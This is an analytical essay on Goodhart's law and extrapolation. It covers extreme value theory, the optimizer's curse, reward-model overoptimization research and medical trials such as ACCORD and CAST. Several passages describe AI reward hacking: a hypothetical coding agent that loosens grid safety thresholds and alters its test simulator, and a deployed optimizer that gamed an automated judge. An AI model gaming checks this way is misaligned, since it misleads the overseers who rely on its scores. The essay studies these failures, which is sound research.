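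Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate such levels. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its central result to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many different quantities follow a bell curve. For most well-known distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u also follow approximately one family of curves. The chance that an observation above u also exceeds a higher level x is about

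(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ is a scale and γ determines the shape of the tail. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very extreme values are relatively common. If γ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential decline. If γ is negative, there is a highest possible value.

As an invented example, take a record of 100 years in which 50 storms raised the sea above 2.5 metres, with σ estimated at 0.3 metres. Solving the formula for x gives these levels:

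| Chance of a higher level in any year | γ = −0.1 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 m | 3.7 m | 3.9 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 m | 4.4 m | 5.1 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2 m | 5.1 m | 6.5 m |

The three values of γ give nearly the same 1-in-100-year level, which the record roughly covers, but their 1-in-10,000-year levels differ by 2.3 metres. With 50 storms, the standard error of γ is about 0.14, so we can't tell from the record which of the three values is correct. A hundred years of daily tides contain more than 36,000 readings, but only the storms above the threshold are used to estimate γ. The engineers could lower the threshold to include more storms, but the formula is less accurate at lower thresholds.

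The theory assumes that the tail settles into one of these shapes and keeps it. If engineers' estimate of γ stays stable as they raise the threshold, that is some evidence for the assumption, but they can only check up to the highest surge on record. If the worst surges come from a kind of storm too rare to appear in the record, the fitted tail can badly underestimate them. The theory also assumes that the process stays the same over time, which is false when the sea level is rising.

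Other researchers apply the theory to predictions from extreme inputs. They often assume that among very large inputs, size and direction are nearly independent, so data on large inputs can be used to predict outcomes for even larger ones. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate percentiles of an outcome. An earlier method for the same task handled only one input variable and had no formal guarantees.

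Knowledge of the underlying process can help more than flexible learning when predicting beyond the tested range. Engelke and colleagues report that weather models learned from data predict record-breaking events less well than physical models do. The equations in a physical model describe how air and water behave in general, including in weather that nobody has recorded.

Extreme value theory estimates how often high values occur if the process continues as before, and Engelke and colleagues assume that the extreme cases come from the same distribution as the data. The theory can estimate how high the sea will rise but not whether a dike will hold at that height. If someone narrows an estuary and so changes how surges build up in it, the old record no longer applies. The same is true when a program sets the fertilizer spreader to 20 units. The agronomist never chose a dose above 4 and would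 not have done so however often she repeated the trial, so her data can't treat 20 units as a rare event.

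## What does a strong optimizer add to ordinary extrapolation?

If bad weather or a delivery mistake moves a farm into untested conditions, the agronomist has no particular reason to expect her prediction to be too high rather than too low. But an optimizer picks the option with the highest prediction among all those it can reach. An option can have the highest prediction because it is good or because its prediction is too high, so the chosen option is more likely than a typical one to be overestimated.

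Suppose a farm can choose among 1,000 untested fertilizer blends, and the predicted yield for each is off by a random amount that averages zero. The prediction for a blend chosen at random will be correct on average, but the prediction for the blend with the highest predicted yield will be too high on average, even though the farm uses the same predictions in both cases. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

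The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple model. Let the proxy be the goal plus an independent error, with both following bell curves (normal distributions) centred on zero. If the goal has variance a and the error has variance b, the average goal among cases with proxy value m is

a/(a + b) × m

If the error and the goal have equal variances, half of any high score is error. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, a fifth of the score is error. In this model, a higher score still means a higher expected goal, so the farm gets less than predicted but more than it would get from a random blend.

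### Search outruns testing

An optimizer may search through far more cases than the limited number of ordinary ones used to audit the proxy. The table below assumes that the goal and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Outputs searched | Average largest of that many standard normal draws | Average error in the winner's score | Ordinary outputs with an error at least that large |
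|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1 in 90 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

An audit of 1,000 ordinary outputs would contain about eleven errors as large as the first winner's, but would have less than a 1 percent chance of containing one as large as the last winner's. To audit as many outputs as the search examines, developers would have to measure the goal a billion times, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

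Normally distributed errors are a favourable case, because the largest error less than doubles when the search grows from a thousand outputs to a billion. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x³ for any x above 1, the largest error is typically around 10 among a thousand outputs and around 1,000 among a billion.

### A rare output that wins on the proxy

Selection can also do harm without leaving the tested range. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in an appendix. A language model can give three answers to a prompt. Each has a true acceptability and a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward. The proxy score is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature.

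| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output 3 has the highest score and the lowest true value. Before optimization this hardly matters, because the model produces it only once in fifty answers. The correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88, so an audit of ordinary answers would make the proxy look good.

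Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, raises the score of a model's outputs while penalizing departures from the original model. Gans models an output's probability after training as proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| λ | Probability of output 3 | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
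|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, optimization mostly replaces output 2 with output 1, so the proxy score and the true value both rise. Once output 2 has almost disappeared, the score can rise further only if output 3 replaces output 1. This replacement raises the score by another 0.021 and reduces the true value by more than half.

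This can happen without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Average acceptability is 0.84 for the best of 4 but only 0.47 for the best of 100, because a sample of 100 usually contains output 3.

Output 3 was already within the support before training. A sample of 100 ordinary answers would contain it about twice, and someone who read them all might notice that the score was wrong. With the bent fertilizer law, by contrast, no observation below a dose of 5 could have revealed the problem. Training also changes only how often each output appears, not how the proxy relates to the goal for any given output.

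### Where the errors are

As selection on a proxy gets stronger, the true value can rise and then fall, or it can fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows both patterns by comparing two proxies for the same five outputs. The first proxy overrates two rare outputs. Under best-of-n sampling, the average true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls toward 0.10. The second proxy scores a worthless output at 0.90, and the model already produces that output half the time. Even mild selection favours it, so the average true value falls from the start.

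If a proxy overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and selection works as well as it would with the true goal. Wahi points out that even a simple score can rank the outputs of a particular task correctly. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without achieving what its developers wanted. A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), describes it as an inevitable result of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimizing hard. That mechanism is plausible, but "inevitable" is too strong because some simple scores rank outputs correctly.

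The distance that optimization moves a system also predicts the damage poorly. Researchers usually measure this distance as KL divergence, in nats. Wahi constructs a case in which a shift of 0.013 nats exposes a larger overestimate than one of 0.280 nats, because the smaller shift goes toward the output whose proxy score is too high. Distance does limit the damage if the errors are bounded. If they all lie in an interval of width w, a shift of d nats can change the average error by at most w√(d/2). But at 2 nats this limit reaches w, which is the most the average error could change anyway, and best-of-20 sampling can move the outputs about that far.

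### Light and heavy tails

When a search covers a very large number of outputs, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare (the tail of the error distribution). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang) models the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and works out what happens as a smaller and smaller top fraction of cases is kept.

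Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.087. The table shows the average quality of the selected outputs for three kinds of error. In every column, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96 before selection.

| Outputs kept, by score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
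| Top 1 in 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that a high score still requires high quality, and selection keeps helping.

If errors are exponentially distributed, each further step up in error is as unlikely as the one before. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it therefore removes the same fraction of good and bad outputs, so further selection leaves average quality unchanged.

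Power-law errors have a heavy tail. In the table, the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x³. To reach a score of 10, an output of quality 0 needs an error of 10, and an output of quality 1 needs an error of 9. The better output is only (10/9)³ ≈ 1.4 times as likely to reach that score. At a score of 100, it is only 3 percent more likely. Quality then has little effect on which output is selected, so the average quality returns to 0.50. Strong selection is worse than moderate selection here, but no worse than choosing at random.

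El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation is ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates may be counterproductive. This limit is 14 percent for a correlation of 0.99, and a limit of 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious. In the table's power-law example, the limit is 30 percent, but the average quality of the kept candidates continues to rise until only about the top 8 percent remain.

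A heavy tail in the goal can offset a heavy tail in the errors. If both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, most cases with the highest proxy scores also have extremely high goal values, so the proxy predicts the goal very well. If the errors have the heavier tail, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

These results are hard to use because the tail is hard to measure. An audit of 1,000 outputs mostly shows the middle of the error distribution, where a heavy tail makes little difference to the correlation. The sample contains few extreme errors, so it is hard to estimate the tail from them.

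### When the errors depend on the goal

The table is based on the assumption that errors are equally likely at every level of quality, which is doubtful for most proxies. A scorer may have more room to overrate a bad answer than a good one, and some bad answers exist only because they fool the scorer.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a worst case of this kind. At every value of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same small variance, so an auditor who compared their average and spread across good, mediocre and terrible cases would find no difference. But the errors have a slightly heavier tail where the goal's value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the selected cases come from ever worse parts of the distribution, and their average goal value falls without limit.

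Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi later studied dependent errors more generally. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that the average goal above a high proxy threshold m is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

where a and b are again the variances of the goal and the error, and c is their covariance (positive if they tend to rise together). If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the goal rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases shrinks to zero. They call this benign.

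The condition on the variances matters because without it, selecting for the proxy can lower the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the fraction is −0.25. But a + c is also the covariance between goal and proxy in ordinary data, so under normal distributions, a proxy that would do harm at the extremes is already negatively correlated with the goal in an ordinary sample.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, errors with a lighter tail do more damage, which reverses the pattern for independent errors. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. Among cases that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is roughly (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger k means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001 for k = 3 and 0.000001 for k = 4. It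 falls because a lighter tail makes a huge error almost impossible unless the goal is extremely small, so a huge score is stronger evidence that the goal is near zero. This is one specially constructed distribution, but it shows that a light tail doesn't by itself make a proxy safe.

A simulation in the 2024 paper suggests how dependence might arise. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences shift toward whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The best algorithm reached a goal value of 56,539, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure had a goal value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the model is too simple to be compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

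*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from the theorems that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm, because nobody can describe the errors of a general-purpose AI system mathematically. It concludes that developers need a fixed limit on optimization and that serious failure is plausibly the default. The need for a fixed limit follows if developers have only the proxy to go by. If they can occasionally measure the goal itself, they can also detect the turning point shortly after passing it, which is good enough if the damage up to then is reversible. The claim that serious failure is the default doesn't follow from the theorems, which describe what happens under each kind of tail but not how common each kind is.

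### Reward-model overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, traced this turning point in language models. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of optimization would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used about 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

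The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score on the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion. If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the regressional effect alone does not explain the β term.

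The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the samples to 60,000. That was a real test of extrapolation, but it covered only one set of models and one further stretch of the curve.

The gold model is the main weakness of the experiment. It was also trained on a limited set of human judgements, so it may score unusual answers wrongly. If an optimized answer exploits an error that both models share, the gold score rises and the experiment records a failure as an improvement. A fall in the gold score shows that the two models score the answers differently, but people might have agreed with the proxy. The gold model also applies a single consistent standard, whereas human raters disagree with each other and get tired. The experiment therefore establishes that optimizing one learned score can lower another that initially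 agreed with it, but human ratings could peak at a quite different amount of optimization.

In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves with methods that train a language model directly on human preferences between answers, without a separate reward model. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the quality of its summaries first rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted the results well. The summaries were again judged by a model, GPT-4, rather than by people.

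According to Wahi, Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that choosing among sampled answers can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, as well as a rise and fall. The pattern depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Wahi also reports that in a deployed system, an optimizer rewrote only the instructions given to a language model. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

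### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

An unlimited optimizer reaches whatever outcome the proxy ranks highest among all those it can bring about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about the goal a proxy must contain for this to be safe. Its theorem covers fixed objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system produced them.

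One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid either trick once they had thought of it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

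Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is the best average result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's goals. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average result when a fully capable agent optimizes an objective unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second result is far worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Depending on the threshold, a catastrophic result could therefore be anything from total ruin to an outcome slightly worse than the fallen robot's.

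If the agent's average performance is at least the threshold V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the goal:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number p measures attainability. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

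Suppose one outcome in a million is good, with a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. Then v is about 0.0005, and with a threshold of 0.5 the expression in brackets is about 4.5 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4.5 billion bits, or about 560 megabytes.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, every outcome belongs to one of L groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. For the agent to reach a good outcome whichever group that is, the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in nearly every group. The designer therefore needs about L good outcomes, each of which takes a few bits to specify.

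For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying an outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is doubtful. A record of everything the software does may well fill terabytes, but the theorem depends only on the number of bits needed to pick out some good outcome. If one in a million possible records is good, that takes about 20 bits. It would take terabytes only if good outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

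They might be that rare if most possible records are random noise, but then it becomes hard to accept the theorem's assumption that the value of each outcome is drawn separately. Under that assumption, learning that a blackout at 3:00 is bad would give the agent no information about a blackout at 3:01. Real preferences have far more structure, and people can rule out enormous numbers of outcomes with a short description.

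Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, but knowing one cell's value doesn't help predict another's. They argue that 1/p would remain huge, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But their calculation also requires all the outcomes in a cell to be attainable in exactly the same environments. If different outcomes are attainable in different environments, a large cell is much easier to reach than any one of its members. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact year of grid records and still be nearly certain to produce some year without a blackout. If it could reach the most attainable cell half the time, 1/p would be 2, and the minimum in the example would drop from 4.5 billion bits to 9 bits.

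The theorem also requires the goal to be independent of what is attainable. But people form their preferences in the world they live in, and much of what they value already exists and so is attainable. Finally, the agent in the theorem knows its environment exactly and finds the true maximum of the proxy. Current systems do neither. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent under weaker optimization pressure can do better than the uninformed policy even with very little information about the goal.

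These objections weaken the estimate of how many bits a safe objective needs, but they don't make a short objective safe. A designer who groups outcomes into cells has to know which ones belong together, including outcomes nobody has seen. "No blackouts" covers a vast number of good years, but also a year in which the agent prevents blackouts by disconnecting most customers in advance.

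## Did conditions change at the extremes, or was the causal model wrong?

A farm that kills its crop with 20 units of fertilizer should go back to using less, because smaller amounts do raise the yield. A farm that hires extra trucks in the hope of a bigger harvest should stop, because no number of trucks will raise the yield. Both farms increased a proxy without improving the harvest, but Manheim and Garrabrant call the first kind of failure extremal and the second causal, and they divide each kind further.

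### A model too simple, or a real change of regime

Sometimes a single law holds everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. Suppose the true yield at dose x is 2x − 0.005x³, but an agronomist has learned only the linear part, 2x. At the highest tested dose, 4 units, the true yield is 7.68 and the linear law predicts 8. The agronomist could easily mistake the 4 percent gap for noise. At 20 units, the linear law predicts 40, but the true yield is zero. The cubic term affects yield at every dose, so a more precise trial at ordinary doses would have revealed it.

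In a regime change, the relation itself changes once a variable passes some value. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. With a threshold of 10 and constants of 0 and −5, the goal drops from 10 to 5 as the proxy crosses the threshold, and doesn't return to 10 until the proxy reaches 15. The bent fertilizer law also has a regime change, since its penalty is exactly zero up to 5 units and applies only above that.

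The change can be in the world or only in the measurement. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. But a wind gauge may also read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The relation between measured wind speed and storm damage then changes, even though wind of a given actual speed does the same damage as before.

### Three ways to intervene in the wrong place

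Causal failures begin with a real correlation and go wrong because of where someone intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases:

- Metric manipulation: someone sets the proxy directly. A teacher who raises pupils' grades in the register has not taught them anything.
- Intervening on an intermediary: someone changes a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy. Knowledge leads to correct answers, which lead to good grades, so a teacher who hands out the answers raises the grades without raising knowledge.
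- Intervening on a shared cause: someone changes a variable that affects both the goal and the proxy. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both rise.

The last case differs from the others because the goal can improve. Suppose each score is the sum of general skill and knowledge of that test's subject, and that skill and the two kinds of subject knowledge are independent and have equal variance. The correlation between the two scores is then 0.5. If training brings every pupil to the same high level of skill, both averages rise, but the correlation falls to zero. A pupil's score on one test then no longer predicts their score on the other, so choosing pupils by their first score no longer helps to find those who will do well on the second.

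Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a planner who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The measurements are right, but windmills slow the wind. One windmill makes little difference, but many in one area could make the measurements useless. This failure is causal because the planner's action changes the wind, yet it gets worse with more optimization, as an extremal failure does.

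### Structure, function and randomness

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a later typology on behalf of the research group Convergence Analysis. It sorts failures by which part of a causal diagram people got wrong. The diagram's structure is its arrows, which show what affects what. Each variable also has a function, the formula that turns its causes into its value, and a random component.

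Developers of Alzheimer's drugs may have been wrong about causal structure. They targeted the amyloid plaques found in patients' brains, but the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them need not help. Biologists studying metabolism were wrong about the function. They expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but Max Kleiber's measurements in the 1930s pointed to the 3/4 power. For an animal twice as heavy, the two formulas differ by only 6 percent. For one 10,000 times as heavy, the 2/3 power predicts a rate 464 times as high, and the 3/4 power predicts one 1,000 times as high. An example of a mistake about randomness is assuming that very severe accidents are rarer than they are, and so preparing too little for them.

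Mateusz classifies causal failures as mistakes about structure and extremal failures as a special case of mistakes about function. They are only a special case because a function can also be wrong at ordinary values. For example, doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens, but early contact turned out to help the immune system tolerate them. The advice had the direction of the effect wrong, so even mild avoidance did harm.

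The typology also classifies mistakes by when they arose. People may have learned a false diagram, a true one that later went out of date, or one that was true until they acted on it. Mateusz adds that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by acting on the variables in it. If that seems to happen, the diagram left out something its formulas depend on. The planner's diagram, for example, was missing an arrow from windmills to wind speed.

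### Starting with a small push

You can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by raising the proxy a little, using the same method you would use on a large scale, and measuring the goal. If the causal model is wrong, even a small increase won't improve the goal, just as turning a barometer's dial doesn't change the weather. If the relation is causal but changes at extremes, a small increase will help and only a large one will fail, as with fertilizer, which improves a crop until too much of it harms the plants.

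The test has weaknesses in practice. It examines the lever, not the proxy, so the teacher who trains test-taking skills would pass it, because both scores rise even though neither causes the other. It can also require a large experiment, because small pushes have small effects. If half the push has half the effect, an experiment needs about four times as many subjects to detect it, so a trial of 10,000 patients would grow to 40,000.

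The effect on the goal may also come late. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim warns that perverse effects sometimes become obvious only after long delays. He alludes to a campaign in China to kill birds that ate crops. The birds also ate insect pests. A small trial might show a gain at the first harvest, before the insects had multiplied.

Finally, the method used to push the proxy may affect the goal by another route. A drug that raises a proxy can also have side effects on the heart, which violates Woodward's condition that an intervention should affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. This problem recurs in medicine, where researchers in several large randomized trials have pushed a proxy hard and then counted deaths.

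### Blood sugar in ACCORD

Glycated haemoglobin measures average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Among people with type 2 diabetes, each additional percentage point goes with an 18 percent higher risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and a 12 to 14 percent higher risk of death. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported the result of the ACCORD trial, which tested whether lowering glycated haemoglobin to normal would save lives.

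The trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients to a target below 6.0 percent or to the usual 7.0 to 7.9 percent. Their average age was 62, and their median level at the start was 8.1 percent. After a year, the median was 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. Judging by the observed correlation, this 1.1-point difference should have reduced deaths by about 12 to 13 percent.

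Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22 percent higher in the intensive group, a hazard ratio (the ratio of event rates in the two groups) of 1.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.46. That is one extra death for every 95 patients treated. The safety committee recommended stopping the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years. The rate of nonfatal heart attacks was 24 percent lower in the intensive group, but the rate of deaths from cardiovascular causes was 35 percent higher. The main outcome, which combined those deaths with nonfatal heart attacks and strokes, did not differ significantly between the groups (hazard ratio 0.90, interval 0.78 to 1.04).

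This looks like an extremal failure, because milder control had helped. In an earlier British trial (UKPDS), intensive treatment brought the level to about 7 percent and reduced a combined measure of diabetes-related harm. According to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*, overweight patients in that trial who took the drug metformin had a 36 percent lower risk of death than those on conventional treatment. But UKPDS patients were newly diagnosed and about nine years younger on average than those in ACCORD, so the two trials did not test milder and stronger control on similar patients.

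Two other trials pushed blood sugar down in patients who had been ill for years. The figures come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

| Trial | Patients | Median level at the start | Level reached, intensive and standard | Deaths in the intensive group | Severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 8.1% | 6.4% and 7.5% | 22% more | 16.2% and 5.1% |
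| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 7.2% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 7% fewer (not significant) | 2.7% and 1.0% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 9.5% | 6.9% and 8.4% | 6.5% more (not significant) | 21.1% and 9.9% |

The ADVANCE patients reached the same 6.4 percent as those in ACCORD without excess deaths, so that level does not seem dangerous in itself. But their level fell only 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD, and far fewer of them had severe low blood sugar.

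*Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a review, reports that people at first considered hypoglycaemia responsible for the harm in ACCORD, but that later analyses found other predictors of death, including high blood sugar at the start. Gerstein and colleagues classified only one death in each group as probably related to hypoglycaemia. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, describes a later analysis that linked the excess risk to patients' average blood sugar during treatment. In the version that Matthew Riddle and colleagues published in 2010, the excess risk was confined to patients whose average stayed above 7 percent.

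If very low blood sugar had killed the patients, we would expect the extra deaths among those who reached the lowest levels. Riddle's result instead suggests that the cause was something about the treatment of patients whose blood sugar did not come down. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the trial did not assign patients to these subgroups at random, and people who respond badly to several drugs at once may be sicker to begin with.

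Even the excess of deaths is disputed. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a reanalysis of the ACCORD data, adjusts for patients who switched treatments and concludes that intensive treatment protected patients. That conclusion depends on a statistical model of switching, whereas the original comparison of 257 deaths with 203 relies only on random assignment.

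Gerstein and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the blood sugar level reached from the effect of how doctors reached it. The intensive group's blood sugar fell further and faster than the standard group's, and its patients took more drugs, changed doses more often and gained more weight. Manheim argues that even randomized trials do not reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors. Testing five factors, each present or absent, would take 32 groups, with about 320 ACCORD patients in each. The trial is therefore good evidence against using this treatment strategy in such patients, but poor evidence that the relation between blood sugar and death changes at some particular level.

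### Haemoglobin in CHOIR

Chronic kidney disease often causes anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of a hormone the kidneys normally make, raises haemoglobin and improves patients' quality of life. Observational studies and small trials had linked haemoglobin levels above 12 grams per decilitre with fewer complications. In the CHOIR trial, Singh, Szczech and colleagues tested a higher haemoglobin target (*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, 2006).

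Researchers assigned 1,432 patients at 130 American sites to a haemoglobin target of 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre and followed them for a median of 16 months. In the higher-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the lower-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

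CHOIR's quality-of-life results resemble an extremal failure, in which a moderate push helps and a stronger one adds nothing. We cannot tell whether the same is true for the heart, because both groups received the drug. A moderate dose might have protected the heart, had no effect on it, or harmed it slightly less than the high dose did.

As in ACCORD, the harm may have come from the treatment rather than from the level it produced. The high group's haemoglobin reached an average of only 12.6 grams per decilitre, although its patients received nearly twice as much epoetin, 11,215 units a week against 6,276. *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* (Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues, 2008) examines the effect of the dose separately from that of the haemoglobin level. *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease*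 (McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues, 2013) examines the same question without regard to the assigned targets. Neither analysis can settle whether the dose caused the harm, because doctors gave the largest doses to patients whose haemoglobin failed to rise, and a poor response is often a sign of more serious illness.

The trial had other weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, and 38 percent of the patients left early without having had any of the counted events. *Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* reports a separate trial in which 58 patients with full correction of anaemia and 47 with partial correction had a cardiovascular event, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Like CHOIR, this trial indicates that the higher target does not prevent cardiovascular events, but it leaves the size of any harm uncertain.

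### Extra heartbeats in CAST

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saves lives.

The trial's design is unusually informative about causal structure because the drugs were already known to move the proxy in every patient randomized to receive one. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. They then randomized the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to receive either that drug or a placebo.

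After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The relative risk was 2.5 (interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal rhythm and cardiac arrests, but the relative risk of these events was 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

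Plenty of healthy people have hardly any extra beats, so the patients ended up in a normal range of the proxy, not at an extreme. They died more often anyway. That counts strongly against the idea that conditions changed at extreme values, and it suggests that extra beats are mainly a sign of a damaged heart, much as the barometer's reading is a sign of low pressure.

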